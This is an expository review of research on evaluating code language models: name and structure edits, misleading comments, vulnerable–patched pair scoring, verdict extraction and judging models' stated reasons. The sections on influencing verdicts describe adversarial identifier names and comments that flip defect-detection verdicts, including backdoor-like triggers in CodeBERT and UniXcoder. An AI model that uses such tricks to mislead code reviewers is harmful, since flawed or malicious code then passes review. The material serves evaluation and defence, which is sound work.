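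A test with only two options can't fully distinguish a model that follows the names from one that guesses, because every wrong answer is the donor's description. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.4% is about what random guessing would give. Adding a third, unrelated description would help, because a model that was guessing would choose it about as often as the donor's.

The summaries don't have this problem. Under misleading names, they were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, though closest to the correct one. In one completion task, the original function computed the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a list's numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original and the anonymous names. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model ignored the half-written calculation and wrote code that counted odd and even numbers. This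 is a single case, but an unfamiliar appearance alone is unlikely to produce that particular error.

The comparison between anonymous and misleading names also answers most of the objection that edited code is merely unusual. Misleading names come from real functions, while names like `func0` are rare in ordinary code. If unusualness were the cause, anonymous names should do at least as much harm as misleading ones, but they do much less. The comparison isn't conclusive by itself, because a mismatch between names and code is also unusual. But that unusualness doesn't explain why summaries would drift towards the function the names came from.

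### Where names matter less, and attempts at a remedy

Names influence models much less when nearby code shows the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three large models to identify the types of 317 variables. The surrounding code determined each type, for example by assigning a list to the variable. They renamed only that variable, using either a placeholder or a name typical of a different type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points compared with the original names, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Renaming therefore doesn't always disrupt models. This control was milder than the main tests, though, which replaced nearly every name in the program.

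Shen and colleagues warned the large models that names might be unreliable, showed them examples, or told them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. This raised several summary scores on code with misleading names, but never to the level reached with the original names.

The small models were trained further on anonymised code. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's summary score under misleading names rose from 12.31 to 15.95, while its score with the original names fell from 22.22 to 20.73. With an even mix of original and anonymised code, the original-name score fell only to 21.34, but the misleading-name score rose only to 13.17. The summary metric measures too little for these results to establish that the training improved comprehension.

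### Rewriting the structure

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska applied their five edits to programs from CRUXEval and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and asked nine models to predict the outputs. Most of the models were told when an answer was wrong and could try again, for up to five rounds. They report drops of up to 70 percentage points. The table shows selected results on LiveCodeBench, in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of its original score each model kept after unrolling.

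| Model | Original | Renaming | Loop conversion | Unrolling | Share kept after unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 18.4 | 29 |
| SemCoder, 7B | 48.0 | 62.4 | 40.1 | 15.2 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 50.5 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 29.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 29.6 | 30 |

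The last column is suspiciously uniform, with a 3-billion-parameter model and two of the strongest commercial models losing nearly the same fraction of their correct answers. A likelier explanation than equal fragility is that only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled, and the study counted the rest as failures. This is an inference, because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how many programs each edit applied to. Until that number is known, the 70-point drop shouldn't count as a measure of fragility.

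Renaming applies to nearly every program, so its results are easier to interpret. Most scores went up, possibly because the researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program and seem to have counted a program as solved if the model got either one right. The study reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 19.8% of the programs only after renaming. Its score rose by 14.0 points, so it must have failed 5.8% that it had solved before. The same calculation gives 9.2% for SemCoder. Gemini 3's fall from 100% to 68.1% is harder to explain, especially as GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing.

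Spiess and colleagues found much smaller effects on CRUXEval with a similar set of structural edits: swapped operands, swapped branches, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, and inserted code that never runs. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.2% to 95.8%. Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B scored 42.6% before the edits and 43.0% after. Among the small models, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-7B fell the most, from 47.0% to 37.2%. In a separate renaming test, they replaced the names with common ones from 50 large Python projects, chosen at random. Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B fell by 2.1 points and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B model by 1.1.

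GPT-5.2 was the exception again, falling from 99.2% to about 76% under both renaming and structural edits. But it had lost almost as much when only the inputs changed, so the edits may have stopped it from recalling published answers. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how it handles names or loops. An evaluator should therefore run this test on new programs.

CRUXEval is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of names, because every function in it is already called `f`. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced all names with neutral placeholders and measured the effect on 17 models. The models lost 2.4 points on average on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, whose functions have meaningful names.

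### Small models and students on the same programs

In their comparison with undergraduates, Le and colleagues tested changes to both names and structure on 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Besides meaningless and misleading names, they used control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into blocks and runs them inside a loop, with a variable tracking which block comes next. Software companies use such obfuscation to make their code hard to copy. The researchers ran each edited program to confirm that it still behaved the same. The table shows accuracy at predicting outputs, in percent. The last column combines flattening with meaningless names.

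| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
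| Qwen3, 0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |

The two strongest models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern as Face/Off. Meaningless names lowered their scores by a point at most, while misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12. Most of the 7B model's loss was in JavaScript, where it fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. With ten functions per language, a few difficult ones could account for the difference between languages.

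A drop in accuracy after flattening is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because following the flattened program requires keeping track of an extra variable. A drop after unrolling is also weaker evidence, because unrolling makes the program longer. Le and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as the number of states in a flattened Python program rose. One would expect this of a model that traces the code but sometimes makes mistakes in tracking its position in the program.

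The bottom two models score too low to tell whether their apparent perfect robustness is real. Qwen3-0.6B was right 5.2% of the time on the original code, so it couldn't have lost more than 5.2 points however much it relied on names. The same problem affects any comparison of small and large models by points lost. Comparing the share of its original score that each model lost is fairer, but still requires enough correct answers on the original code.

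A low score may also reflect the prompt. The figures in the table are averages over 21 prompts. With the plainest prompt, Phi-4-mini scored 0% on every version of the programs. When the prompt asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example, it scored 65% on the original code, 35% with meaningless names and 45% with misleading ones. Each percentage comes from only 20 functions, but the drop is visible once the model can do the task. Before interpreting scores that barely change between versions, an evaluator should find a prompt, or easier programs, on which the small model is right at least half the time.

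Size alone doesn't predict how much a model depends on names in this study. SmolLM3 did better than every 7- and 8-billion-parameter model except the distilled one, and both of the leaders had training in step-by-step reasoning. (On another renaming test, which swaps Python's built-in functions, larger models did worse. A later section covers it.)

### Influencing a verdict through names and comments

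Programmers can influence a model's verdict on their code through the names and comments they choose. Le and colleagues give the example of malicious software with harmless-sounding names.

Comments may be a bigger problem than names, since they can contain whole sentences. Lam and colleagues inserted generic comments that contradicted the code, and models that answered without first reasoning lost an average of 13.5 points at predicting outputs. Putting the false statements in `print` calls instead, which a tool can't simply strip out, had nearly the same effect (13.3 points).

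Misleading comments hurt the smallest Qwen2.5 model most on CRUXEval. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) version lost 25.1 of its 43.3 points, while the 14B, 32B and 72B versions lost 16.7, 10.8 and 10.2. Smaller models weren't always hurt more, however. On LiveCodeBench, the 14B and 32B versions lost more than the 7B one, and Llama 3.1 8B lost only 8.1 points on CRUXEval.

A model can learn this weakness from ordinary data. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study what they call natural backdoors, which arise from clean data and normal training. These work much like planted backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that a chosen phrase triggers a chosen answer. The researchers searched for identifier names that would reverse the verdicts of three small models trained to detect defects in C code. The table shows how often, in percent, the names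 they found did this.

| Model | From "not defective" to "defective" | From "defective" to "not defective" |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.1 | 57.2 |
| CodeT5 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| UniXcoder | 62.3 | 73.8 |

These are worst-case figures because the researchers looked for the most effective names. The figures don't show how often ordinary names mislead a model. The models are also old and were right only 60% to 66% of the time before any renaming. CodeT5 was nearly as accurate as CodeBERT but much harder to influence, so a model's accuracy on the original code doesn't show how vulnerable it is to renaming.

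Chen and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training data. In the code search and summary tasks, every name they examined contained at least one token that occurred unusually often alongside the target answer in clean training examples. Removing that token weakened the effect far more than removing any other part of the name. The token is the same kind of shortcut as the hospital in the X-ray study. But the correlated tokens did little on their own and had to appear in particular combinations, so the correlation isn't the full explanation. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size, made almost no difference in defect detection.

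Further training to unlearn the names already found reduced the average reversal rate from 37.7% to 1.9% in CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 1.2% in UniXcoder, without lowering accuracy. This defence works only on names that have been found first, and the others tested worked inconsistently.

A simpler precaution is to strip the comments and replace local names with placeholders before the model sees the code. This stops the code's author from influencing the model through them, but it also removes any accurate clues they contain. Aditi suggests generating answers for several equivalent versions of the code and flagging any disagreement, which the study doesn't test. If a model judges a function "safe" but changes its verdict when the names are replaced, a code reviewer would have good reason to read the function by hand.

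## Telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions

A security fix is an edit meant to change what a program does. The paired test checks whether a model's verdict changes too. The evaluator shows the model a function with a security flaw and, separately, the same function after the commit that fixed it. The model gets credit for this vulnerable–patched pair only if it classifies the first version as vulnerable and the second as not vulnerable.

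The two versions can be almost identical. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, give the example of a Linux kernel fix that adds a single asterisk:

```c
/* vulnerable */
ethtool_cmis_page_init(&page_data, 0, offset, sizeof(rpl));

/* fixed */
ethtool_cmis_page_init(&page_data, 0, offset, sizeof(*rpl));
```

Here `rpl` is a pointer, so the first version passes the size of the pointer instead of the size of the data it points to, which can corrupt memory. The function's names and purpose are the same in both versions, so a model that relies on those will classify both the same way.

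### The trouble with scoring functions one by one

Most research on vulnerability detection has focused on single functions. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% framed the task this way. Such papers usually report accuracy or F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

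Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects vulnerable functions when they are rare. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions whose test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 others. A model that labeled every function safe would score 97.3%. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 97.0% after training on PrimeVul. With false alarms limited to at most 0.5% of the harmless functions, it missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones.

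A model that labels every function safe gets an F1 of zero, but a model can get a high F1 without identifying the flaws in the functions it flags. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word occurred in a function. On BigVul, one of the two most popular datasets in their survey, it reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published system. On Devign, the other, it reached 0.62 against 0.68. Word counts did much worse on a third dataset, DiverseVul (0.11 against 0.48), so how well this shortcut works depends on the data. Word counts are of little use for telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version, because the two share most of their words. PrimeVul includes such a pair only if the versions share at least 80% of their text.

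Poor data also inflated the older scores. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that only 25% of the functions BigVul labels as vulnerable really are, and they found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set also appeared in its training set. After training on BigVul, StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68% on BigVul but 3% on PrimeVul, which has more accurate labels and no such duplicates. Training on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score only to 18%.

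Single-number scores are still common. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on several programming tasks, including vulnerability detection with PrimeVul data. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 54.5% accuracy on vulnerability detection, although their generation scores were 31.8% and 61.1%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the small model recognises flaws as well as the large one, or whether neither is much good at it and one flags far more functions than the other.

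### Four outcomes and a model that ignores the code

Researchers had collected pairs before PrimeVul, but Ding and colleagues scored each pair as a unit and named four possible outcomes:

- Correct: the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.
- Both flagged: it calls both versions vulnerable.
- Both cleared: it calls both versions safe.
- Reversed: it clears the vulnerable version and flags the fixed one.

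Pair-correct is the share of pairs with the first outcome. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses the net score, which is pair-correct minus the share of reversed pairs.

The reason for subtracting the reversed pairs becomes clear with a model that pays no attention to the code. Suppose that it flags each function with probability p, independently of everything else. Its four outcomes then have these probabilities:

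$$P(\text{both flagged}) = p^2 \qquad P(\text{both cleared}) = (1-p)^2$$

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{reversed}) = p(1-p)$$

The last two are equal, so the net score is 0 for every value of p. Pair-correct varies with p and reaches 0.25 when p is 0.5, so a fair coin gets a quarter of the pairs right.

F1 behaves worse. With n pairs, this model correctly flags np vulnerable functions, wrongly flags np fixed ones and misses n(1 − p) vulnerable ones. Therefore

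$$F_1 = \frac{2np}{2np + np + n(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

F1 rises with p, so the model can improve its F1 just by flagging more functions. If it flags every function, its F1 is 2/3, or about 0.67, and its pair-correct score is 0.

The net score also stays at zero for a more realistic failure. Suppose a model nearly always flags functions that copy memory and nearly always clears functions that print text, but the fix doesn't change how likely it is to flag a function. The probability p now differs from pair to pair, but within each pair a correct outcome is still as likely as a reversed one, so they cancel.

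The net score is also the flag rate on vulnerable functions minus the flag rate on fixed functions. The first rate is the share of correct pairs plus the share of both-flagged pairs, and the second is the share of reversed pairs plus the share of both-flagged pairs, so the both-flagged share cancels. Accuracy on a test set of complete pairs is therefore (1 + net score)/2, so it doesn't have F1's problem, although an accuracy of 58% sounds better than the equivalent net score of 0.16.

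### What 68 models did

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models through commercial interfaces on PrimeVul, four other published sets of pairs, and one set they pooled from several sources. They also ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set. They ran each model three times on each function and took the majority verdict.

Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, F1 closely followed the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, with a rank correlation of +0.86. Its correlation with pair-correct was only +0.16, with an interval that includes zero (−0.16 to +0.46). GPT-5.2 had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six sets, but its pair-correct on those five sets was between 0.08 and 0.12.

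The table shows some of the results on the 1,000 pooled pairs. The first two rows are calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Correct | Reversed | Net score | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Coin | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.254 | 0.037 | 0.217 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.628 |
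| GPT-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.142 | 0.115 | 0.027 | 0.172 | 0.568 | 0.393 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.202 | 0.210 | −0.008 | 0.325 | 0.262 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.007 | −0.003 | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.664 |

Grok 4.3 has the same F1 as a rule that flags every function, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B nearly matches it because it flags almost every function. Among the three Qwen2.5-Coder models, F1 falls as size increases because the larger models flag fewer functions. None of the three has a net score clearly different from zero.

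Pair-correct can mislead as well. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores higher on it than Claude Opus 4.8, getting 207 of 1,000 pairs right compared with 177. But Qwen3-8B also reversed 112 pairs, while Opus reversed 19. If random variation caused Qwen3-8B's 112 reversals, it should also have produced about 112 correct pairs by luck. Subtracting those would leave Qwen3-8B with 95 correct pairs, and the same calculation leaves Opus with 158. When the models gave the two versions different verdicts, Opus had them the right way round 90% of the time and Qwen3-8B 65% of the time.

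Opus has a higher average net score than Qwen3-8B across the six sets (0.114 against 0.090), but Qwen3-8B leads on two of them and ties on a third. Most of the sets contribute only 200 pairs, so a difference of a few hundredths on any one set may be chance. The choice of measure also matters, since by pair-correct Qwen3-8B leads on four sets and ties on another.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is a starker example. It matches Qwen3-8B almost exactly on pair-correct (0.202) but reverses slightly more pairs than it gets right. The same model did as well as its 32-billion-parameter relative at filling in missing lines of HumanEval solutions.

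For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score includes zero. With 1,000 pairs, these intervals typically extend about 0.03 either way, so a model in this group could have a slight ability that the test was too small to detect. The 37 models have little else in common, and the share of functions they flag ranges from nearly all to hardly any.

Flipping a coin gives a pair-correct of 0.25, which is higher than that of 65 of the models. This doesn't make them worse than chance, because a coin often gives the two versions different verdicts, while the models tend to give both the same one. For 64 of the 68, the two verdicts agreed more often than independent verdicts would have. The median model flagged both versions in 5.5% more of the pairs than expected from its flag rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdicts. This fits the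 models with a net score near zero, but it is too strong for the 30 with clearly positive net scores, since those models respond to the fix in some pairs.

### Size, reasoning and security training

Much of the effect of model size doesn't show up in pair-correct. In the Qwen3 family, pair-correct rises only from 0.180 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.233 for the 14-billion one. The net score is 0.033 with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.096 with 4 billion, 0.122 with 8 billion and 0.141 with 14 billion. The best open models, two versions of Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, score about 0.21, as does Grok 4.3.

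Reasoning before the verdict also seems to matter. Of the 15 open models with a net score above 0.05, 14 write out their reasoning before they answer. This may be partly because the prompt asks for the verdict on the first line and a justification after it, so a model without a separate reasoning stage, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, has to answer before it has analysed anything. Reasoning first isn't enough by itself, though, since SmolLM3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B model both do so and each scores about 0.01.

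Training for security work didn't help on this test. The seven open security-trained models had net scores between −0.03 and +0.04. One of them, OpenVul-Qwen3-4B, flags 96% of functions as vulnerable, compared with 40% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. Its F1 is higher (0.668 against 0.496), which would suggest the training worked, but its net score is lower (0.032 against 0.096). Cichoń and Dmitruk gave every model the same prompt and didn't measure how much the wording mattered, so the security-trained models might do better with the prompts used in their training.

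### Reading the verdict and leaving room for it

A model's score can also depend on how the evaluator extracts a verdict from its answer and how long the answer is allowed to be.

A simple program can look for the required verdict line, or a second language model can read the whole analysis and identify its conclusion. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared the two methods on all 68 models, using three models as readers. At the median, the choice of method changed pair-correct by only 0.001, but for individual models the change ranged from −0.11 to +0.17.

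The large changes had identifiable causes. Ministral 3 8B often put its verdict in bold type, which the program failed to recognise in 14.1% of cases. Allowing for the formatting raised its pair-correct from 0.083 to 0.114. VulnLLM-R-7B, a security model, used the answer format from its training instead of the one in the prompt for 27% of functions. A version of gpt-oss-20b altered to stop it refusing requests wrote "vulnerable" on the verdict line for almost every function, but often reached a different conclusion in its analysis. The readers raised its pair-correct from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18.

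A language model used to read verdicts from other models' answers can add errors. One of the three readers often misread "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", which lowered GPT-5.2's pair-correct score from 0.111 to 0.064. In a separate check, Grok 4.3 was given 86 empty answers and reported "not vulnerable" for all of them. It is safer to require a fixed verdict line, extract it with a program that tolerates formatting differences, and count missing verdicts separately. A reader can then help find models whose analysis contradicts their verdict.

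A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. PrimeVul's published settings allow 1,024 tokens per answer. With that limit, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of answers, compared with 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and none at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11.0% of answers at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the 32,768-token limit in 10% of cases.

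The token limit's effect on the score is less certain. On 90 pairs, GPT-5.2's pair-correct score was 0.067 with the short limit and 0.089 with the long one, a difference of 0.022 (interval −0.022 to +0.067). Cichoń and Dmitruk treat this effect as small compared with that of the choice of model or dataset. But an increase at the top of that interval would double the model's score, and the measurement covers only one model. An evaluator should raise the limit until nearly every answer contains a verdict, especially for small reasoning models. One distilled 8-billion-parameter model gave no verdict line in 19% of its answers at a limit of 32,768 tokens.

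### Older scores and newer pairs

The first scores on PrimeVul's pairs were very low. After training on the dataset, StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right and labeled both versions not vulnerable in 88.3%. Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which got 12.9% right when it reasoned step by step. Their simulated random guesser got 22.7%, so they concluded that GPT-4 couldn't outperform guessing.

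That conclusion depends on ignoring the reversed pairs. The random guesser reversed 24.7% of the pairs and GPT-4 only 8.3%, so GPT-4's net score was 0.046 and the guesser's was slightly below zero. Of the 564 test pairs, GPT-4 got 73 right and reversed 47. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in fifty. GPT-4 was bad at the task, but it did respond to some of the fixes.

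Later scores for a single model given only the function have stayed low. In 2026 the seven commercially hosted models got between 7% and 18% of PrimeVul's pairs right, and Qwen3-8B got 17%. Cichoń and Dmitruk put the best result on any published set of pairs, without special training, at about 22%. They also cite a much higher score of 64% on PrimeVul, but it comes from a system of several cooperating models rather than a single model. The system first writes down how the code is supposed to behave and then looks for violations.

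Because PrimeVul has been public since 2024, newer models may have seen its fixes in training. A model could then raise its net score by recalling which version is the fixed one, without any analysis. VentiVul, the dataset that contains the asterisk fix, reduces this risk. Lu and Lagaisse built its 263 pairs from 200 Linux and Chromium flaws disclosed from May 2025 onwards. They tested four open language models released before then, along with older specialised detectors. They report that most of these models failed to tell the vulnerable functions from the fixed ones.

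But their set-up restricted the language models' reasoning by limiting answers to 384 tokens and switching off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only one of the four with such a mode. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, the same model reasoned before it answered and had a net score of 0.106. The two tests used different pairs, so the results aren't directly comparable, but VentiVul would be a better test with reasoning switched on.

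The evaluator also has to show the model each version separately. In the pooled set, the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, because fixes usually add a check. A model that saw both versions together could just call the shorter one vulnerable.

### Functions that can't be judged alone

The main objection to all of these results is that the question may have no answer, because whether a function is dangerous often depends on code outside it. Risse and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, in which a function divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. A value of zero would crash the program, so the function is safe if every caller rules out zero, but the function's own code doesn't show whether they do.

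To find out how common this is, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. They confirmed that 151 were the source of a flaw. In all 151, a reader needed information from outside the function to be sure of the flaw, most often how another function it called behaved or what values callers could pass in. The researchers then took 90 functions labelled as secure and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

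These findings apply a strict standard, under which the function's text must settle beyond doubt whether it is vulnerable. A reviewer who sees an unchecked division can reasonably flag it without reading every caller. The invented programs also show only that a function could be vulnerable in some program, which is true of most code that trusts its inputs. But a model can't give that answer to a yes-or-no question. Even a model that understood the code would flag most functions if it treated doubtful cases as vulnerable, or clear most of them if it treated those cases as safe, and these are the patterns that lower pair-correct.

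The fixed version of a function can be harder to judge than the vulnerable one. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that collects a long message in a block of memory. The original stored the message's length in a variable too small for it, and the fix uses a larger type. The fixed function still calls a helper named `erealloc` and uses the result without checking it. GPT-4o flagged the fixed version because the standard function `realloc` can return a null pointer when memory runs out. In this program, `erealloc` stops the program instead of returning a null pointer. GPT-4o had no way to determine that, and its answer counted as wrong.

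Missing context can't account for everything, though. Every model is missing the same surrounding code, yet some get a clearly positive net score while others get zero. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations can also rank many of the pairs correctly, as a later section describes. The functions' text must therefore contain some usable information. How much is unknown, because nobody has measured how well human experts do on the same pairs, so a net score of 0.2 could be poor or close to the best possible.

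### Giving the model the surrounding code

Li and colleagues set out to refute the view that language models can't tell vulnerable code from fixed code. They collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from real projects, along with the surrounding code for each, including the functions it calls (to a depth of two), type declarations and global variables. This context averaged about 13,000 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the functions themselves. They tested 13 models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters on 400 of the pairs.

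When given only the functions, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, much as in earlier studies, and small models did about as well as large ones. In the full set-up, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy, and the smaller models reached about 60%. DeepSeek-R1 classified both versions correctly in 37% of the pairs, and the models flagged both versions as vulnerable in only about 10%.

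Li and colleagues compare the result with the 25% expected from coin flips, which isn't the right baseline for the reasons given earlier. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of 67% on complete pairs corresponds to a net score of 0.34, well above the 0.22 of the best model in the later study. It must have reversed only about 3% of the pairs. Its main weakness was missing flaws, and it found slightly fewer than half.

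It is much less clear that the added context caused the improvement, because the full set-up also changed several other things. The prompt described the type of weakness in the vulnerable version. Comments in the code marked the statements connected to the flaw, and the model was instructed to concentrate on those. A developer checking unfamiliar code would have neither the description nor the marked statements.

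The scoring changed as well. GPT-4o compared each model's explanation with the official description of the flaw. A model that flagged the vulnerable version for the wrong reason got no credit for it. If it flagged the fixed version because of some unrelated problem, it was told to disregard that problem and try again, up to four times. This is fairer to a model that notices a second, genuine flaw, and it isn't an easy way to gain points, since a model that gave the same explanation for both versions would still have a net score near zero. But it means that the 67% and the earlier 50% to 55% measure different things. (The next section looks at scoring by explanation.)

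The study does refute the strongest form of the claim, because a good model given enough help can tell many vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. Li and colleagues read fixed functions on which DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 disagreed, and found that the model that was wrong had usually noticed the fix but misjudged it as insufficient. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the fix in only 2 of its 21 errors, and DeepSeek-V3 in 6 of its 16.

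To isolate the effect of context, an evaluator would run the same pairs with and without the surrounding code, keeping the rest of the prompt, the hints and the scoring the same. Tests of small models need an extra control, because a longer prompt can itself cause failures. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B model gave no usable answer in 32% of cases in this study, and the prompts it failed on averaged about twice the length of the others. Adding an equal amount of unrelated code to the version without context would show how much of a small model's score depends on prompt length.

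## Checking a model's stated reasons against its verdict and its code

A yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck, even on a vulnerable–patched pair. A stricter test gives credit only when the model's verdict and its stated reason are both right. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict with a wrong reason. The C function `get_conn_text` uses `strncpy` to copy a string and reads past the end of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable. But it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` line as good practice, so a developer who trusted that report would probably fix the wrong line.

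A model can also predict a program's output correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a model that believes the one-pass function `sort_descending` sorts any list would predict the right output for [1, 3, 2] but the wrong one for [2, 1, 3]. So an evaluator can use the model's stated reason to learn how it might do on inputs that the test left out.

### Fixing the right reason in advance

The evaluator should write down the root cause before reading any model's answer, because a fluent explanation of the wrong flaw can be persuasive. For a published flaw, the evaluator can draw on evidence such as the official description, the fix and the developers' discussion of it. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 draft root causes from such material. Two of the researchers then worked out the causes of 100 flaws without seeing the drafts, and their conclusions matched the drafts in every case. GPT-5 had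 marked another 94 flaws as unresolved, and human reviewers could settle only 14 of them. The test uses the 114 settled flaws, each with a vulnerable version, a fixed version and the surrounding code.

Each model gives a verdict and a root cause in separate fields, and a judge model compares the root cause with the reference. The judge accepts different wording but rejects a reason that names the wrong variable or check, or that is too general to connect to the code. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) has its judge consider four points: the type of weakness, the code involved, the root cause and how an attacker could exploit it. It uses a judge that was not among the tested models so that no model would grade its own reasoning.

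A model may flag the fixed version of the code for some unrelated problem, so that version needs its own scoring rule. Lu and colleagues don't count such a flag as an error, because the fix shows only that the documented flaw is gone. Sun and Meng do, which makes their rule stricter about false alarms.

### How far to trust the judge

Evaluators usually report agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

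$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. Correcting for chance matters most for weak models. If two judges each accept a random 10% of answers, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa is 0.

In the study by Lu and colleagues, two people independently labelled 360 answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.85. GPT-5 disagreed with the final human labels on about 9% of the reasons it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted, so it was slightly too strict.

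A lenient judge can greatly inflate a small model's score. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) checked three judges by hand on 400 answers that Qwen3-4B gave about vulnerable functions. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them (15%), mostly because Qwen3-4B had named a similar type of weakness and the judge didn't examine the rest of the answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B named the right cause for only about 9% of vulnerable functions. At that rate it would get about 35 of 400 right, so 59 false acceptances would nearly triple its score. GPT-OSS-120B, another of the judges, made one error on the same 400 answers.

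Judging a model's reasons is harder still without a known flaw to compare them against. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that frees a record and then passes the record's name to a log. A model correctly reported a use of freed memory, but it wrongly identified an earlier helper function as the one that freed the record, because it relied on an outdated comment. The same comment misled the judge. Hu and colleagues make the model fill in a form that lists each pointer and each operation on it. A program, with some help from a language model, then checks the entries against the code. They report that this method exposes 87% of the errors that a judge reading free text misses. It also works on code with no known flaw, although it can't establish that the model found the flaw that matters most.

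### What the stricter score changes

Lu and colleagues tested ten models with two prompts, one of which named the type of weakness to look for. The leading models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had a detection F1 of about 60% to 65%. Their reasoning F1, which counts a flagged vulnerable function only if the model names the right cause, was about 29% to 50%.

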